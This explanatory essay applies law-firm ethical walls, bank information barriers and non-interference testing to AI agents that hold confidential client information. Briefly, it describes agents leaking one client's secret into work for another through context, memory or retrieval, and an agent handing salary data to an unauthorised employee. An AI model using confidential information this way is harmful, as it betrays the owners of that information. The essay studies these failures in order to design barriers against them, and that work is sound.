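# Information barriers and clean rooms as designs for AI systems that hold confidential knowledge

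## What tainted knowledge is and where an AI system can hold it

An information barrier is any arrangement that keeps information in one part of an organisation from reaching or shaping work in another. Law firms set one up when a lawyer who knows an opposing client's secrets joins them. Banks put one between staff who advise companies on confidential deals and staff who trade those companies' shares. A software company building a substitute for a rival's product may keep its programmers away from anyone who has studied the rival's code. In each case, the organisation wants to keep working even though it holds information that some of its people must not use.

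Companies now give some of this work to AI agents. An agent is a language model (a program that generates text) with tools that let it search files, query databases and send messages. An agent that serves many clients will hold many clients' secrets. The firm running it then has the same problem as lawyers and bankers, but the agent stores information quite differently from a person.

Tainted knowledge is information that a person or system holds but may not use for the current task, because someone else owns it or because it came with a duty attached. Suppose a company called Cedar is for sale. Alder, which wants to buy it, hires an advisory firm, and the firm's AI agent helps prepare the bid using papers that include a board minute setting Alder's maximum price at 40 million. A week later Birch, a rival bidder, asks the same firm for help with its bid. The 40 million figure is tainted for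 the Birch job, though the agent can still use it in its work for Alder.

Whether the figure is tainted depends on how it was obtained. If an analyst at Birch reads Alder's published accounts and works out that Alder cannot raise more than about 40 million, Birch may use that number freely. *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, which contains the federal civil law of trade secrets, expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. So nobody can identify tainted knowledge from its content alone.

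### Access, use and disclosure

A barrier may be meant to prevent improper access, use or disclosure. Access would mean the worker on the Birch job opening Alder's file. Use would mean letting the figure shape the advice given to Birch. Disclosure would mean telling Birch, or anyone else outside the Alder job, what the figure is.

An agent can use a secret without disclosing it. Suppose that without knowing Alder's limit of 40 million, the agent would have advised Birch to offer 38 million, and Alder would have won Cedar. Because it knows the limit, the agent recommends 41 million and supports the number with a table of recent sales of similar companies. Alder then loses Cedar to Birch because of its own secret, even though nobody at Birch has heard the limit and a reviewer who searched the advice for "40 million" would find nothing.

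A well-known human version is the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). Grand Metropolitan had retained the law firm Dorsey & Whitney over a possible tender offer for Pillsbury (a public offer to buy stockholders' shares). James O'Hagan, a partner at the firm who did no work on the matter, bought Pillsbury shares and call options (rights to buy shares at a set price). When Grand Metropolitan announced its offer, the price jumped and he sold at a profit of more than $4.3 million. The Court held that trading of this kind can be securities fraud even if the trader passes the secret to nobody, and that the fraud is complete when he uses the information, not when he obtains it.

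Trade-secret law draws similar lines. Under the U.S. Code, a person can misappropriate a secret by acquiring it when they know, or have reason to know, that it came by improper means. A person can also do so by disclosing or using it without consent, for instance after receiving it under a duty to limit its use. A bid limit could well qualify as a trade secret, since the definition covers all types of financial and business information, as long as the owner takes reasonable measures to keep the information secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. Alder gave the firm its figure willingly, so the firm acquired it properly, and any wrong would lie in how the firm later uses or discloses it. The statute also covers some secrets that a person learned by accident or mistake.

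Most computer security controls access. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) points out that access control restricts who may read a file but not what a program does with the contents afterwards. A filter on outgoing text controls disclosure, and it would have let the 41 million through. Use is the hardest of the three to police because it may leave no trace in the text.

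### Where the figure can sit

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write an agent's next step in a form that, without its time subscripts, is

next action ~ f( · | p, Tr, M )

Here f is the language model, p is the user's request, Tr is the running record of what the agent has done and what its tools have returned, and M is memory that lasts from one task to the next. The agent draws its next action from the model, given p, Tr and M. The formula leaves out the environment, which includes the files and databases that the tools can reach. Alder's figure could be in any of these.

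Tainted knowledge normally arrives in the context, the text from which the model produces one response, which includes instructions, documents and the conversation so far. For example, somebody at Alder types the figure, or the agent opens the board minute. The context lasts for one session, a single run of the system that starts from a defined text and ends when the system discards the context. Ending the session therefore deletes this copy. Removing the line partway through the session is less thorough, because the agent may already have written plans and drafts that build on it.

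Many agents also keep a memory store of records from one session that the system can load in later ones. The agent might save a line such as "Alder: ceiling 40m, prefers cash". *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) describes always-on assistants whose memory files become part of the model's context. The firm can delete a record like any other file, but to remove the figure completely it must also find every summary that repeats it. Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking assistant that stores one user's grocery budget and mentions it to a different user in another session. They add that current benchmarks typically reset the context between tasks, so the scores would not reflect such a leak.

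The firm keeps the bid papers in its document store, with an index that lets the agent search them. Retrieval means searching this index and placing the results in the model's context. A search for "Cedar valuation" on Birch's behalf could bring up Alder's board minute because it is relevant. If the firm deletes the minute, it must also remove the minute's index entries, which may contain passages copied from it.

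Notes and logs can also hold tainted knowledge. The agent may leave working notes and drafts, and the surrounding software may record each tool call so that engineers can trace faults and compliance staff can check what happened. The firm can usually delete these records, though it may have legal duties or other good reasons to keep them. Without logs, for example, it will struggle to show that its barrier worked.

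Shared infrastructure is easier to overlook. Two agents may use the same cache (a temporary store of recent results that saves the system from repeating work) or the same scratch folder. Processing can leave the figure there without anyone deciding to store it. These copies are often short-lived, but if an outside supplier runs the machines, the firm depends on the supplier to delete the copies.

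The last place is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that hold what the model learned from its training data. Reading the board minute does not change the weights. The figure can get into them only if somebody trains the model on the Alder material, for example by using transcripts of old jobs to improve the agent. Removing the figure is then a research problem, because no single entry holds it.

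One typed sentence could end up in all six places. Closing the session is the easiest way to delete a copy, but it leaves the other five.

### Keeping the figure from the worker, or the worker from the task

An organisation has two basic strategies. It can withhold the information from the worker, as a software company does when it makes sure the people who write its code never see a rival's code. Or it can assign the task to someone else if a worker already has the information, as a law firm does when it excludes a lawyer who holds the other side's confidential information from the case.

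With people, keeping the informed worker away has an obvious drawback, because the person who knows most about an industry is often the one who has to stay out. American law also limits a former employer's power to keep that worker away. Under the U.S. Code, a court that grants an injunction over a trade secret may not bar a person from taking a job. Any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

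A human adviser carries everything they know from one meeting to the next, but an AI agent has only what is in its model and what its session can reach. If the firm starts a second session of the same model with none of Alder's text, no shared memory and no path to Alder's documents, it can treat that session as a different worker for most purposes. This holds only while the figure is outside the model. If the figure is in the weights, every session of that model has it, and the firm would have to keep the model itself off the Birch job.

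Telling an informed agent to disregard the figure is neither strategy, because the figure and the task are still in the same context. The instruction also may not work. Fairoze and colleagues found that a number in a model's context can affect its ordinary answers even when the model refuses to reveal the number, and *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports that a secret word influenced stories in which it never appeared.

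### Changing 40 to 50

Reading the advice to Birch is not enough to tell whether it is clean, as the 41 million shows. Computer scientists have a stricter standard called non-interference, which requires the output to be the same whatever the value of the protected information. Researchers at SRI, an institute in California, developed the theory, and Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published it in 1982. In his lecture slides, Stephen Chong of Harvard traces the underlying idea to a 1976 definition by Cohen that compares two runs of a system whose inputs differ in only one item.

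Applied to the example, the test goes like this. Run the Birch job twice, with everything the same except that Alder's papers give the limit as 40 million in one run and 50 million in the other. If the agent recommends 41 in one and 51 in the other, the figure got through. In symbols, let A(s, x) be the advice when Alder's limit is s and everything else the agent receives is x. Non-interference requires

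A(40, x) = A(50, x)

and the same for every other pair of limits and every x. One pair that differs is enough to show a failure. One pair that matches proves rather little, because the agent might ignore the figure at 40 and 50 and act on it at 30.

Sabelfeld and Myers stress that confidentiality is a property of all the runs a program could make, and that nobody can establish it from a single run. In their example, a public variable starts at 0, and the program changes it to 1 only if a secret variable equals 1. When the secret is 0, the program never touches the public variable, but anyone who sees that it is still 0 learns the secret. An agent that warned Birch to "be ready to go higher" only when Alder's limit exceeded Birch's budget would have the same flaw, because Birch could infer from a missing warning that Alder's limit did not exceed that budget.

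Language models add a complication, because they usually pick their words partly at random and two runs on identical inputs can differ. The comparison then has to be between probabilities:

P(advice | 40, x) = P(advice | 50, x)

for every piece of advice the agent might give. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent recommends more than 45 million in 20 runs out of 100 when the papers say 40, and in 60 out of 100 when they say 50. No single report would give the game away, but the frequencies do. Sabelfeld and Myers call this a probabilistic channel and regard it as dangerous where an observer can run the system repeatedly.

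The test changes Alder's papers and keeps everything else the same. A real Alder with 50 million to spend might have made a higher public offer, and Birch's adviser is entitled to react to public offers, so both runs must show the same ones. The test also detects only leaks of information that differs between the runs. An agent that turned Birch away in both runs would pass, although Birch might infer from the refusal that the firm already acts for a competitor. To check for that leak as well, the firm needs a third run in which Alder never hired it.

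Non-interference is stricter than the law, in that a harmless change of wording counts as a failure. It does have one practical attraction for AI systems. Nobody could have sent O'Hagan back to trade again in ignorance of the Pillsbury plan, whereas a firm can copy an agent's session, edit one number and run it again. (If the figure is in the weights the comparison gets expensive, because somebody has to train the model a second time on altered papers.)

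### Whose consent counts

Alder could lift the restriction, but Birch and the firm cannot. The U.S. Code makes it wrong to disclose or use a trade secret "without express or implied consent", and it defines the owner as whoever holds rightful title to the secret or a licence in it. In O'Hagan's case, the Supreme Court likewise treated a company's confidential information as property that the company has the exclusive right to use. The SEC Historical Society's *Fair To All People* recounts that the appeals court had overturned his conviction because he owed no duty to Pillsbury, whose stock he traded. The Supreme Court looked instead to the duty he owed to the source of the information.

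The rule exists because permission from Birch or the firm would not protect Alder. Birch stands to gain from the figure and the firm stands to earn Birch's fee, while Alder bears the loss.

This matters for AI agents because developers build them to follow orders from both the user, here someone at Birch, and the operator, the firm that runs the system. The user may type "use everything you have", and the firm's standing instructions may include the same order. The user's and operator's authority over the agent's work doesn't extend to Alder's figure. The framework by Siu and colleagues separately checks whether a command comes from an authenticated source and whether information may flow from its source to its destination. In their example, a properly logged-in employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent is allowed to see the personnel database but the employee isn't, so an agent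 that complies gives the employee information they have no right to see.

Consent also covers only certain uses. When Alder gives the firm its limit for the bid, it presumably agrees to the use of that limit in that bid only. Telling Alder about another use may not be enough to permit it. The Supreme Court said that a trader who tells the source of his information that he plans to trade on it escapes liability under the securities-fraud provision, because he no longer deceives anyone, but it also said that the provision does not cover every breach of a fiduciary's duty. It would be safer for the firm to ask for Alder's consent. But asking would reveal that a rival bidder wants the firm's help, which may be Birch's secret, so the firm would first need Birch's consent.

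## Ethical walls in law firms

An ethical wall, also called a screen, keeps a lawyer who knows a client's secrets away from work in which the firm could use them against that client. Suppose a lawyer named Reed helped Alder prepare its bid for Cedar and knows that Alder's limit is 40 million. She then joins a law firm that represents Birch. The firm cannot delete the figure from her memory, so it must either drop Birch or keep her off Birch's bid.

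### How one lawyer's knowledge can disqualify a firm

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct for lawyers. The Model Rules are not binding on their own, but most states have adapted them into binding rules.

Under Model Rule 1.6, a lawyer may not reveal information relating to a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, the work requires the disclosure, or one of a short list of exceptions applies. The lawyer must also make reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure and unauthorised access. Rule 1.9 continues the duty after the job ends. Reed still may not reveal Alder's information, and she may not use it to Alder's disadvantage unless it has become generally known. She also may not represent Birch against Alder's interests in the same or a substantially related matter unless Alder gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

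Rule 1.10 extends that last ban to her colleagues. While lawyers are associated in a firm, none of them may knowingly represent a client if a conflict with a current or former client would prevent any one of them, practising alone, from doing so. This rule, called imputation, treats what one member of a firm knows as known to all. Without an exception, Birch would lose its lawyers because Reed had joined their firm, even if she worked in another city and had never met them.

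Screening is the exception. Model Rule 1.0(k), as reproduced by the D.C. Bar, defines it as isolating a lawyer from any participation in a matter through procedures that the firm imposes in time and that are "reasonably adequate under the circumstances" to protect the information. Downey Law Group's *Ethics Screens* (2011) counts up to six elements of a screen across the Model Rules, of which the three in this definition always apply.

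For a lawyer who changes firms, Rule 1.10 adds further conditions:

- The firm pays the screened lawyer no part of the fee from the matter.
- It promptly sends the former client a written notice that describes the screening procedures, states that the firm and the lawyer are complying with the rules, mentions that a tribunal may be able to review the screen, and promises a prompt answer to written questions and objections.
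- The screened lawyer and a partner certify that they have complied, at reasonable intervals if the former client asks in writing and again when the screen ends.

An ethical wall doesn't help a firm that acts for and against the same client at once. *Conflicts of Duty with former Client*, a summary of the leading English case, explains that such a firm has a loyalty problem even if no confidential information crosses the wall. If the advisory firm in the earlier example were a law firm still acting for Alder, it would probably need consent from both bidders, however good its wall.

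### Where a screen works without consent

States disagree about whether a firm can screen a lawyer when the former client objects. According to *Private Screening*, an article on Colorado's rules, the 2002 Model Rules did not let firms do so, but a number of states had rejected this position by the time Colorado's Supreme Court took up the question in 2006. Colorado then allowed screening in narrow circumstances. The D.C. Bar reports that the ABA changed its own rule in 2009 by a vote of 226 to 191.

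New York traditionally disqualified the entire firm even if it used a screen, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Attorney Professional Forum*. Illinois allows screening when a lawyer joins a firm but not between existing members, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest*. The Bar Association of San Francisco's *Ethical Walls Are Not a Panacea for Imputation of Conflicts* notes that California accepts a screen only if the arriving lawyer did not substantially participate in the earlier matter, whereas the Model Rule accepts one even if she did. Reed helped prepare Alder's bid, so a screen could keep her new firm from being disqualified under the Model Rule but probably not in California.

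When a screen does not cure a conflict, the client's consent usually does. But according to the comments to the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest*, the risk may be so severe that consent cannot cure the conflict.

### Building the wall

The firm starts with a conflict check, ideally before Reed arrives. It compares her former clients and their opponents with its own list. The check requires her to disclose something about her old work, which Model Rule 1.6 permits as long as the disclosure does not compromise legal privilege or otherwise harm the client. Pereyra (2026) writes in *Long Horizon Agents and Ethical Walls* that most large US firms run the check on software from Intapp. The post was written for Harvey, which sells AI to law firms and whose product enforces such walls.

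Once the check turns up Alder, the firm sends its staff a notice naming Reed and the matter and forbidding anyone to discuss it with her. It also sends a notice to Alder. Guidance in the North Carolina State Bar's *The Expansion of Attorney Conflict Screening* calls for written notice as soon as practical, and before any confidential information leaks to the firm's other lawyers.

The firm then locks Reed out of Birch's files. Alder's papers stayed at her old firm, but if the new firm had once represented Alder itself, it would also have to keep Birch's team out of Alder's old files. The firm assigns Birch's work to people who don't work with Reed, and may put them on another floor and remove her from their email groups. She and Birch's team promise in writing not to discuss the matter with each other, and the firm sets penalties for breaking that promise. The firm then sends reminders, monitors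 the screen and collects the certifications. The California Lawyers Association's *Elements of Effective Ethical Screens* (2023) lists separation, file limits, internal penalties and monitoring among the factors that may affect whether a screen works.

Timing matters more than any of these. JD Supra's *California Lawyers Association*, a summary of the same opinion, treats a screen as too late if the lawyer has already given material information to people working on the matter. If Reed mentions the 40 million on her first morning, locking the files that afternoon does not undo the disclosure.

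### Why KPMG's wall failed

The leading English case, *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), involved accountants. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied the standard for solicitors to them because they had done litigation work. KPMG had investigated a lawsuit for Prince Jefri of Brunei under the name Project Lucy. Between 1996 and 1998, 168 of its people worked for him, for about £4.6 million, and the firm learned what he owned, where it was and which companies he held it through. In July 1998, after this work had ended, the Brunei Investment Agency hired KPMG to trace money that had left its funds while the prince was its chairman. KPMG did not tell him about the new job, Project Gemma, or ask for his consent.

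KPMG admitted staff to Project Gemma only after they confirmed they held none of the prince's confidential information. Those who worked in London had their own file servers and a separate room with restricted access, in a different building from the forensic accounting department. KPMG deleted Project Lucy's electronic records, and its solicitors held the paper ones. The solicitors interviewed everyone on Project Gemma and obtained sworn statements. They also contacted 146 people who had worked for the prince, all of whom confirmed they had not discussed confidential matters outside their team. The solicitors could not trace another 23, who had left the firm.

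The House of Lords still stopped KPMG from continuing. Lord Millett gave the main reasons, and Mr Justice Laddie quoted the key passages a few months later in the England and Wales High Court case *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999). The former client must first show that the firm holds his confidential information and proposes to act for someone with an opposing interest in a matter where the information may be relevant. The firm must then show that there is no risk of the information reaching the people on the new job. Lord Millett started from the view that information moves within a firm unless special measures stop it.

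Lord Millett set the standard high because the firm's duty is to keep the secret, "not merely to take all reasonable steps to do so". A former client should not have to bear any avoidable risk, however slight, without agreeing to it, though the risk must be real rather than fanciful or theoretical. He adapted a Canadian test that asked for clear and convincing evidence that the firm had taken "all reasonable measures" to prevent disclosure. He replaced "all reasonable" with "effective", so a firm can lose even if it took every reasonable measure.

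KPMG lost because of how its wall was structured. Lord Millett accepted that such barriers can work, but thought an effective one had to be an established part of the firm's organisation. KPMG had put its wall up for the occasion, inside a single department, and relied on sworn evidence from the staff involved. It could delete confidential information from its servers, but its accountants would still remember it. Both projects had rotating teams whose members could come from other jobs and return to them, and Lord Millett thought it very difficult to prevent unwitting disclosure among so many people.

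Some lawyers took this to mean that an improvised wall can never be enough, but Laddie disagreed in the *Young* case. Accountants at Robson Rhodes had helped 659 members of the Lloyd's insurance market to sue the auditors Pannell Kerr Forster, and the two firms then announced plans to merge. Only a handful of people held the secrets, and the work had earned about £67,000. Laddie thought the crucial question was "will the barriers work?", regardless of when the firm had built them.

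The defendants challenged the claimants to describe how a harmful leak might happen, but Laddie refused to make them do so because nobody can tell in advance how mistakes will be made. One claimant had pointed out that "even an innocent answer, or a silence" might help the other side, the same danger as the missing warning in the Birch example. Laddie let the merger go ahead on condition that the three accountants still at the firm stayed out of any premises where people connected with the disputed audits or the lawsuits worked. The accountants could also have no professional contact with those people until the lawsuits ended. He did not restrict social contact because, with the other restrictions in place, he considered the risk of a leak at a party fanciful.

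### Kirk and the 17-minute call

The California Court of Appeal's *Kirk v. First American Title* (2010) arose from a 17-minute phone call. Lawyers bringing four class actions against First American, a title insurer, wanted to hire Gary Cohen as a consultant. During the call they told him their theories of the case, their worries about the defence and their estimates of the claims' value. Cohen turned the job down. More than a year later he joined the law firm Sonnenschein, and the following month First American's three main defence lawyers moved to the same firm, though to different offices. By April 2009, two months after the team's move, First American had spent over $5.5 million on legal fees in these cases.

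The plaintiffs objected two days after the team arrived. That night Sonnenschein's general counsel sent a memorandum to every lawyer, paralegal and secretary in the firm. It barred Cohen from working on the class actions and from accessing the related computer files. Nobody working on the cases could discuss them with him, and nobody could give him non-public papers about them. He would receive no share of the fees, and anyone who ignored the procedures faced discipline.

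Yet Cohen soon spent 3.35 hours helping the same team with another First American case, which raised a legal issue that was also at issue in the class actions. About six weeks later, he swore that he had not spoken to or emailed the team, apart from a brief encounter at a partners' retreat. The plaintiffs produced evidence of the work, and the trial judge believed that Cohen had simply forgotten it. The judge disqualified the whole firm, holding that California law made this automatic, and added that the wall had not been "a complete success".

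The Court of Appeal reversed the order. It held that the law presumes a lawyer's confidential knowledge has spread through the firm, but that the firm can rebut the presumption by proving it screened him adequately. For any screen, the court required the firm to impose it promptly when the conflict arises and to take measures that prevent a leak, since declarations that no leak occurred are not enough. Other elements vary with the case, and the court listed the typical ones as separation by office and department, bans on discussing the matter and sanctions for breaching them, controls on files, no share in the profits, and continuing training in professional duties.

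Cohen had left Sonnenschein by the time of the ruling, so the court told the trial judge to examine the screen in retrospect. The Orange County Bar Association's *Vicarious Disqualification of Law Firms in California* (2016) calls *Kirk* the first precedential California case to let a private law firm avoid disqualification with an ethical wall. Another panel of the court followed *Kirk* in *Fluidmaster* (2018, available on Justia), in which a screened associate had also left the firm during the appeal.

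Both *Bolkiah* and *Kirk* put the burden on the firm, but they differ on what a court may weigh against the risk. Under *Kirk*, a California judge may consider the client's right to its chosen lawyers and the cost of replacing them, although public trust in the justice system comes first. In *Bolkiah*, KPMG lost after asking the House of Lords to balance a low risk against its own interests and those of its new client.

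### Can an outsider trust the wall?

Alder cannot inspect Reed's new firm, so it has to rely on a letter and some certificates from people who will lose a client if the wall fails. Cohen's declaration shows the risk, because the trial judge thought him honest and his sworn account was still wrong. Lord Hope said in *Bolkiah* that after a leak it may also be very difficult to prove how and when the information got out, and who passed it to whom.

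Defenders of screening reply that the firm has a great deal to lose. Pereyra lists disqualification of the entire firm, malpractice claims, professional discipline and the loss of important clients. The ban on sharing the fee also means Reed gains nothing directly if Birch wins.

This reply is persuasive for deliberate leaks but weaker for the accidental ones that worried the judges in both cases, because a lawyer who has forgotten a piece of work, or doesn't realise that a remark gives something away, is not weighing up penalties. Penalties also depend on detection, and Alder might never suspect anything if Reed's knowledge led Birch to bid 41 million.

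Outside checks help more. Washington State adapted its rule for licensed legal technicians, *Rule LLLT RPC 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest*, from the rule for lawyers. It lets a former client request updated affidavits showing that the firm has actually complied with the screen, and ask a court to review or supervise it. In the *Young* case, the claimants could send an independent auditor to inspect Robson Rhodes' computers, and the firm would pay if the auditor found that it had not complied. An auditor can confirm that a file has been removed but can't verify that three accountants haven't disclosed what they know.

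Courts sometimes reject a screen that seems adequate. Bernabe, who writes a blog on lawyers' professional responsibility, describes *Ullman v Denco*, in which a firm had hired a paralegal from another firm. The court found that the firm's measures matched and sometimes exceeded screens that other courts had approved, but held that they would not be effective.

It is probably impossible to know how often screened information leaks. Court decisions cover only the walls that somebody challenged, and nobody challenges a secret use of information that they never discover. The former client's best protection is therefore that the firm bears the burden of proof, so any doubt about the wall counts against the firm.

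### Documents that arrive by mistake

A secret can also reach a lawyer through a wrongly addressed email. Under Model Rule 4.4(b), a lawyer who receives a document or electronic information relating to her case, and who knows or reasonably should know that the other side sent it by accident, must promptly notify the sender. Whether she must also return or delete it depends on other law. California's version is stricter for privileged material. The lawyer must read no more than she needs to establish that it is privileged, and then notify the sender.

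These rules depend on someone being able to stop reading. When Cohen realised that his new firm represented First American, he told the plaintiffs' lawyers that he would delete, unopened, the attachments they had just emailed him. An AI assistant that summarised every attachment on arrival would have read them before he could delete them.

### What the bar authorities say about AI

Formal Opinion 512, the ABA's first formal opinion on generative AI, addressed the risk to ethical walls from tools that learn from what lawyers type into them. Such a tool might later reveal one client's information to a lawyer at the same firm whom an ethical wall bars from seeing it, or to a colleague who uses it for another client without realising where it came from. The ABA concluded in the opinion, issued in July 2024, that lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put the client's information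 into such a tool, and that standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough.

In August 2025 California's Supreme Court directed the State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, to consider moving parts of its AI guidance into the professional rules and adding guidance on AI agents. LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) notes that the existing guidance was not binding. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the version of the amendments that went out for a second round of comment in June 2026. An amended comment to Rule 5.1 would make clear that managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to establish internal policies and procedures on the use of AI.

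The State Bar's summary of the amendments does not mention ethical walls, but comments in the State Bar of California's *New Rule of Professional Conduct 1.10* apply managers' duties under Rule 5.1 to screening arrangements. If the new comment takes effect, a firm would have trouble defending an AI policy that ignored its screens.

A proposed comment to Rule 1.6 may matter more in practice. Under it, lawyers would "reveal" confidential information by exposing it to an AI tool if this created a substantial risk of use inconsistent with their duty of confidentiality. They would have to consider whether the tool keeps the data or trains on it, and whether unauthorised people could access it. A firm could therefore breach its duty even if no one excluded by an ethical wall had read the information.

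The amendments are still proposals and would need the state Supreme Court's approval to take effect. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists them as open for comment until 12 January 2027. The Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* criticises the draft for never using the term "agentic AI", although the court had specifically raised the subject. The State Bar covers agents in separate guidance, which its board approved in May 2026.

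The rules also leave a gap over imputation. Courts presume that a new partner's knowledge has spread through the firm, but it appears unsettled whether they would presume the same of everything in an agent's memory. Rule 1.10 imputes conflicts among lawyers associated in a firm, and an agent is not a lawyer. Pereyra claims that if an agent learns a fact on one matter and then works on the other side of a wall, current ethics rules "unambiguously" treat the new work as contaminated, but he cites no authority for this. Even without imputation, the firm would still owe its duties under Rules 1.6 and 1.9, so it could hardly let the agent use Alder's limit for Birch.

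## Information barriers in banks

A bank's advisers hear about takeovers before the public does, and its loan officers see borrowers' private forecasts. Much of this information is material and non-public, meaning that it would matter to an investor deciding whether to trade and has not yet been made public. The bank's traders deal in the same companies' shares. A law firm with a conflict can turn the new client away, but a large bank that stopped trading the shares of every company it advised or lent to would probably lose much of its trading business, so it tries to keep the information from its traders instead.

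Takeover advice is only one source of such information. *Protecting Firm and Client Information* (Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards, 2020) lists many others. For example, a company that buys currency derivatives may reveal its unannounced earnings to the bank's sales staff. Loan contracts also commonly require borrowers to tell their lenders about material changes in the business (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, *Know Your Customer*, 2026).

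Governments have sometimes tried to remove the conflict of interest altogether. The United States separated commercial banks from investment banks in 1933 and ended that separation in 1999. After the 2008 financial crisis it adopted the Volcker Rule, which bans banks with insured deposits from trading for their own account but lets them act as market makers (dealers who stand ready to buy and sell a security). The EU considered a similar ban but chose to rely on information barriers instead.

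### What Section 15(g) requires

Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act applies to broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Each firm must have, maintain and enforce written policies and procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent it and its staff from misusing material non-public information. The standard depends partly on the firm's business.

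Congress added this duty in 1988, in a law that also exposed firms to penalties for their employees' insider trading. *Broker-Dealer Policies and Procedures Designed to Segment the Flow* (1990), a staff report from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out those penalties. A firm can owe up to three times the profit from an employee's insider trading or a fixed sum, whichever is larger. The SEC must first show that the firm knowingly or recklessly ignored a likely violation, or that its failure to maintain its barrier contributed substantially to the violation.

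Section 15(g) sets a lower standard than *Bolkiah*, in which KPMG's wall had to be effective. A bank can comply with Section 15(g) even if information leaks.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation lets a bank trade a company's shares while the bank's loan officers hold inside information about that company, as long as effective internal arrangements keep the information from the traders.

### One deal, from the first call to the announcement

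Suppose Cedar's shares trade on a stock exchange, where investors value the company at 30 million. Alder hires a bank to advise on its bid for Cedar and tells the bank it will pay up to 40 million. Anyone who knows about the bid can buy Cedar's shares now and probably sell them at a profit once Alder announces its offer.

The bankers advising Alder are on the bank's private side, whose staff receive confidential information as part of their work. Traders, salespeople and most research analysts are on the public side. All 23 firms that SEC staff visited for the 1990 report kept these departments physically apart, restricted access to files, offices and computers, and used code names for sensitive projects.

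Alder's bankers report the bid to the control room, a group in the compliance department that manages the barrier. The control room decides whether the information is material. SEC staff have urged firms to record the reasons for this decision, even when they decide the information is not material, according to Pinedo's *Good Walls, Better Compliance*, a law firm's summary of a later SEC review.

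Timing matters, as it does for a law firm's screen. Some banks started monitoring only after the client signed an engagement letter. The SEC's staff objected in 1990 that bankers often learned the secret well before then. If Alder names its target on 3 March and signs on 24 March, a bank that waits for the signature goes three weeks without watching for suspicious trades in Cedar.

The control room next puts Cedar on the watch list, a confidential list of securities in which compliance staff closely monitor trading. Usually only they, the head of investment banking and a few other senior people know what is on it. Most public-side staff carry on trading as before, because a ban would reveal that something was happening. A bank that suddenly stopped making a market in Cedar's shares would alert other dealers. In 1990 a few regional firms were cancelling employees' trades in watch-list shares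 without giving a reason, and SEC staff thought the employees could probably work out what was going on.

Trading for the bank's own profit is harder to handle. Some firms in the 1990 review let the trading desk continue without telling it the confidential information. Others told it to stop, or gave it one chance to sell what it already held. The SEC's staff concluded that an adequate barrier had to either restrict this trading or review it more closely.

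When the deal is about to become public, the bank puts Cedar on its restricted list, which it circulates widely. From then on, the bank generally doesn't trade Cedar for itself, its employees can't trade it, and its brokers can't encourage customers to. Firms usually cancel trades that break these rules. They can be open about the list at this stage because the deal will soon be announced anyway.

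### Crossing the wall with permission

While Cedar is still on the watch list, Alder's bankers may need help from the research analyst who follows Cedar's industry. Bankers often tried to get such help without explaining why, but SEC staff found in 1990 that the request itself tended to reveal the reason. An analyst who has heard rumours about Cedar can guess why a banker is suddenly asking about it.

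The bank can instead bring the analyst over the wall. Wall crossing means giving confidential information to someone on the other side of a bank's barrier, who is then restricted. Compliance must approve the bankers' request and record who is crossing and when before the bankers explain the bid. From then on, the bank monitors the analyst as if she belonged to the deal team. It may also keep her away from investors or tell her to give neutral answers about Cedar. At some firms that SEC staff visited in 1990, however, bankers decided on crossings alone and told compliance afterwards, and at others compliance kept no record.

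An analyst who hasn't been brought over the wall may write a report on Cedar that the bankers know is wrong. Most firms in the 1990 review stopped or delayed such reports. Large firms could blame the delay on a busy compliance reviewer, but that excuse only worked for a while, and firms generally ended up bringing the analyst over the wall. Two firms refused to interfere and would publish a report they knew was wrong.

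A bank can also bring outsiders across the information barrier. It may tell some investors about a planned share issue, under a confidentiality agreement, to find out whether they would buy. Pinedo notes that most of the broker-dealers in the later review kept a log of these contacts. Some also set a waiting period before lifting restrictions on an employee or group that had received such information.

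Legal screens have no equivalent to wall-crossing, since a screen fails as soon as Reed tells Birch's lawyers Alder's limit. A bank can let information through because the recipient accepts restrictions. Once the analyst learns about the bid, she can no longer trade or comment on Cedar. The arrangement also depends on her using the information to work on Alder's deal, whereas Birch's lawyers would use the limit against Alder.

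An AI system could apply the same rule to a session. Once the session had opened Alder's file, the system would log the access and block that session from opening Birch's. The Brewer-Nash model, a set of access rules for computers, is based on a similar idea.

### Managers who see both sides

Because somebody has to run the whole bank, senior executives may supervise both the bankers who know about Alder's bid and the traders who deal in Cedar's shares. Banks describe these executives as sitting above the wall. Members of the committee that decides whether to lend Alder the money may also have jobs on the public side.

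Risk managers sit above the wall too, because they have to add up what the bank could lose across all its departments. Suppose the trading desk has bet that Cedar's shares will fall. A risk manager who knows about the bid can see that the desk is about to lose money. If she does nothing, the bank takes an avoidable loss. If she cuts the desk's trading limit for Cedar, the traders may work out that good news is coming, even though she has told them nothing about Alder.

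Haselmann and colleagues think regulators have overlooked this conflict. German and EU banking rules require banks to manage risk centrally so that they stay solvent, while insider-trading rules require them to keep the confidential information involved away from traders. Any fix has a drawback. If a bank barred its risk managers from reacting to confidential news, for example, it would know about some risks that it couldn't reduce.

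### Checking the trades

Compliance staff look for leaks by checking trades against the watch list. In 1990 firms commonly began by reviewing the previous 5 to 30 business days of trading, then checked each day's trades on the next business day. At least three large New York firms also kept a "rumour list" of companies whose deals had just become public or were rumoured, including deals in which the firm had no role. For these companies, they reviewed about 30 business days of trading by the firm, its employees and its customers.

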